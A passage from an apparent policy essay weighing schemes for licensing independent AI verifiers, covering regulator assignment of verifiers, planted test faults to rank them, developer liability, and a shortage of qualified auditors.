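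Defenders of licensing can fairly answer several of these points. A government deciding whether to halt a model would decide better with the facts, even if the example of vaccines shows that facts don't settle political disputes. If the government sets the standard, verifiers can compete on how they test but not on how much risk to accept. The threat of losing its licence could also matter more to a verifier than a small fine, because without the licence it would have nothing to sell.

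Verifiers could still compete under random assignment. A regulator could hide known faults in test models and give more work to the verifiers that found the most. The regulator would then learn which verifiers were better before anyone got hurt, which would shorten the kind of delay that protected the rating agencies. This would work only for faults that somebody already knows how to plant, so verifiers could become good at finding those and still overlook new ones.

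Scholl's comparison remains a serious objection to Fathom's version, in which, by his account, developers choose their verifier and its certificate gives them legal protection. The objection is much weaker against a scheme in which a regulator assigns verifiers, a common fund pays them, and developers stay fully liable. Fewer developers might take part in such a scheme, though, unless the law required it.

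A shortage of qualified people would make any of these schemes harder to run. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff a strong system such as one proposed in Massachusetts, under which verifiers would see models before release and could question the companies. Training more people may take longer than many supporters realise, and until then verifiers will have to compete with developers for many of the same specialists. A government with only three or four competent verifiers would also hesitate to revoke one's licence. Scholl notes that governments have already decided not to destroy the large accounting firms because so few would be left.
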